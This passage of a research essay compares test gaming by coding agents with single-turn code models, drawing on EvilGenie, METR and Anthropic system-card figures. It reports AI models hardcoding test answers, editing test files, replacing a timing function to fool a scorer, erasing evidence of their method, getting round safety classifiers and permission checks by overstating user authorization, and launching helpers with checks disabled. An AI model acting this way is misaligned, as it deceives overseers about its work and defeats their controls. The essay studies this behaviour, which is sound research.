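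So most of the cheating behind GPT-5's 76% probably used a method that it could also have used without tools. GPT-5 could have added the same sort of branch to its LiveCodeBench programs but did so on at most three tasks. The limits of the format can't explain this difference, though the task and the prompt might. For the Claude models, much more of the cheating depended on the ability to edit files.

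### Agents whose tests mostly agree with the task

Agents seem to hardcode much less when the tests are correct. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems. It held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and put the rest in a file the agents could read, run and edit.

Nine of the problems were ambiguous, meaning their tests accepted only one of several valid answers or contradicted the problem's rules. In some of these, the expected answer followed no rule, so an agent could hardly pass without hardcoding the expected answers or changing the tests. The table shows the share of problems on which each agent hardcoded expected answers or wrote a heuristic, a method that works for many inputs but does not solve the task in general.

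| Agent and model | Hardcoded, 145 clear problems | Heuristic, 145 clear problems | Hardcoded, 9 ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 44.4% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.1% | 20.7% | 33.3% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 0% | 22.2% |

The three agents hardcoded in 4 of 435 attempts at clear problems (about 1%) and 9 of 27 attempts at ambiguous ones (33%). The second sample is tiny, but the difference is very large. The agents had tools, visible tests and the chance to retry on both kinds of problem, so those features alone did not produce much hardcoding. *X-Coder* found a higher rate in single replies, though with a different model and a different mix of problems.

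Hardcoding did not always help the agents. In its three hardcoding cases on clear problems, Claude stored only a small subset of the test answers and often went on to attempt a real solution. Most of its heuristic programs also failed at least one visible test. Gabor and colleagues count hardcoding as reward hacking but treat heuristics as a gray area, since a partial method might be the agent's best attempt at a hard problem.

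They also tested more models in the same scaffold. Claude Sonnet 3.7 hacked unusually often on clear problems, while o4-mini and GPT-5 hacked more often than it did on ambiguous ones. The hacking rate showed no significant overall trend over time. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, it fell as the models improved, but the researchers caution that stronger models might still hack on harder problems.

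### What newer evaluations show

METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities and behavior, has found gaming in longer agentic tasks. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes agents that exploited bugs in the scoring code or subverted the task setup to get impossibly high scores. Zhong and colleagues cite a case from METR's work in which o3 replaced the function that reports the time in order to mislead the scorer.

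METR also reports that the models showed they knew users did not want them to cheat, and disavowed cheating when asked. This is stronger evidence that a model knew its behavior was unwanted than the Woodall program or most other single-turn cases provide. It does not show that the models knew this because they were working as agents, since a model can answer the same question about cheating in a single turn.

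Anthropic's evaluations suggest that newer models game tests less often but still do it. In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview. A summary of the card, titled *Reward hacking* like the blog post on programming puzzles, gives rates for impossible coding problems. Mythos Preview hacked 37.5% of them with no special instruction and 20.0% when told not to. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 hacked 45.0% and 37.5%, respectively. These figures cover reward hacking in general, so they don't show how much was hardcoding or special-casing.

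The same summary shows that a warning against hacking can have the opposite effect. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, the warning lowered the hacking rate for Mythos Preview from 13.3% to 3.8% but coincided with a rise for Opus 4.6 from 24.0% to 31.6%.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that the model is less likely than earlier ones to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. Internal monitoring still caught rare cases in which it worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. These cases, together with very rare ones in which it launched helper agents with permission checks disabled, made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The model was trying to complete the user's task, but it took actions that a program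 in a single reply could not carry out.

Outside evaluations have found similar cases. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, an Anthropic agent in that study hacked a task despite being told not to cheat or use workarounds. An OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use particular software, then added code to erase evidence of how it had reached its answer.

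Longer projects can also produce overfitting without any test manipulation. *SpecBench* (2026) evaluates agents on software of 1,500 to 110,000 lines and attributes the reward hacking it finds to agents building features in isolation. Those features can each pass their own tests without working together. This resembles overfitting to visible examples on a larger scale, and it depends more on the size of the project than on dishonest shortcuts.

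### Is agentic gaming a continuation of single-turn behavior?

Special-casing is arguably the same act whether an agent or a single-turn model writes the branch. Even without tools, o3 did something equally deliberate after clear instructions not to, and so did o4-mini in a few of its single replies to the puzzles of Khalifa and colleagues. On this view, a model tends to satisfy whatever tests it can see, and an agent has more ways to do so.

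However, the single-turn examples that look most like deliberate gaming come from recent models. OpenAI had trained o3 and o4-mini extensively by reinforcement learning before these tests, while the much older model studied by Austin and colleagues rarely hardcoded outputs. Newer models may have learned to game tests from training on tasks with automatic rewards and then carried the habit into single replies, rather than starting with a single-turn habit that grew into agentic gaming. Experiments have shown that such training can teach hardcoding. *SpecBench* also cites 2025 work by Baker and colleagues in which models trained by reinforcement learning exploited testing software and the behavior transferred between domains.

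Zhong and colleagues did not study where the behavior came from. They note that models from different companies cheat in different ways, which makes it unlikely that greater size alone is responsible. This is consistent with training playing an important role, but it doesn't identify which part of training.

The main reason to think the agentic setting adds something new is that an agent can find out that its program failed, while a single-turn model cannot. An agent may write a correct program, learn that a test rejects it, and then have to decide whether to game the test. The five detailed runs and the large effect of letting GPT-5 and o3 end the task both support this argument. Editing test files is also new in the agentic setting, and it accounts for most of the cheating by Claude models on these tasks.

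The novelty argument also has a weakness, because a contradictory test in the prompt presents much the same choice before the model has written anything, as o3's early plan shows. Standard single-turn benchmarks seldom create this conflict on purpose, and their visible examples usually agree with the specification, so a model that can solve the problem gains nothing by special-casing them. Low rates of hardcoding on MBPP or HumanEval are therefore weak evidence of what the same models would have done with a contradictory test.

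A conflict between the tests and the task seems to matter more than tools. GPT-5 and o3 cheated on most conflicting tasks without tools when the instructions were loose, while agents with tools rarely hardcoded when the tests were sound. Feedback probably increases test gaming too, but its effect on a model without tools is uncertain.

Researchers could reduce that uncertainty without a new experiment by using the records from the LiveCodeBench runs to count how many first replies passed an impossible test under each of the four prompts. To find out whether the tendency came before agentic training, they would also need to give the same 103 tasks to an older model that could solve the easier ones but was never rewarded for passing tests.
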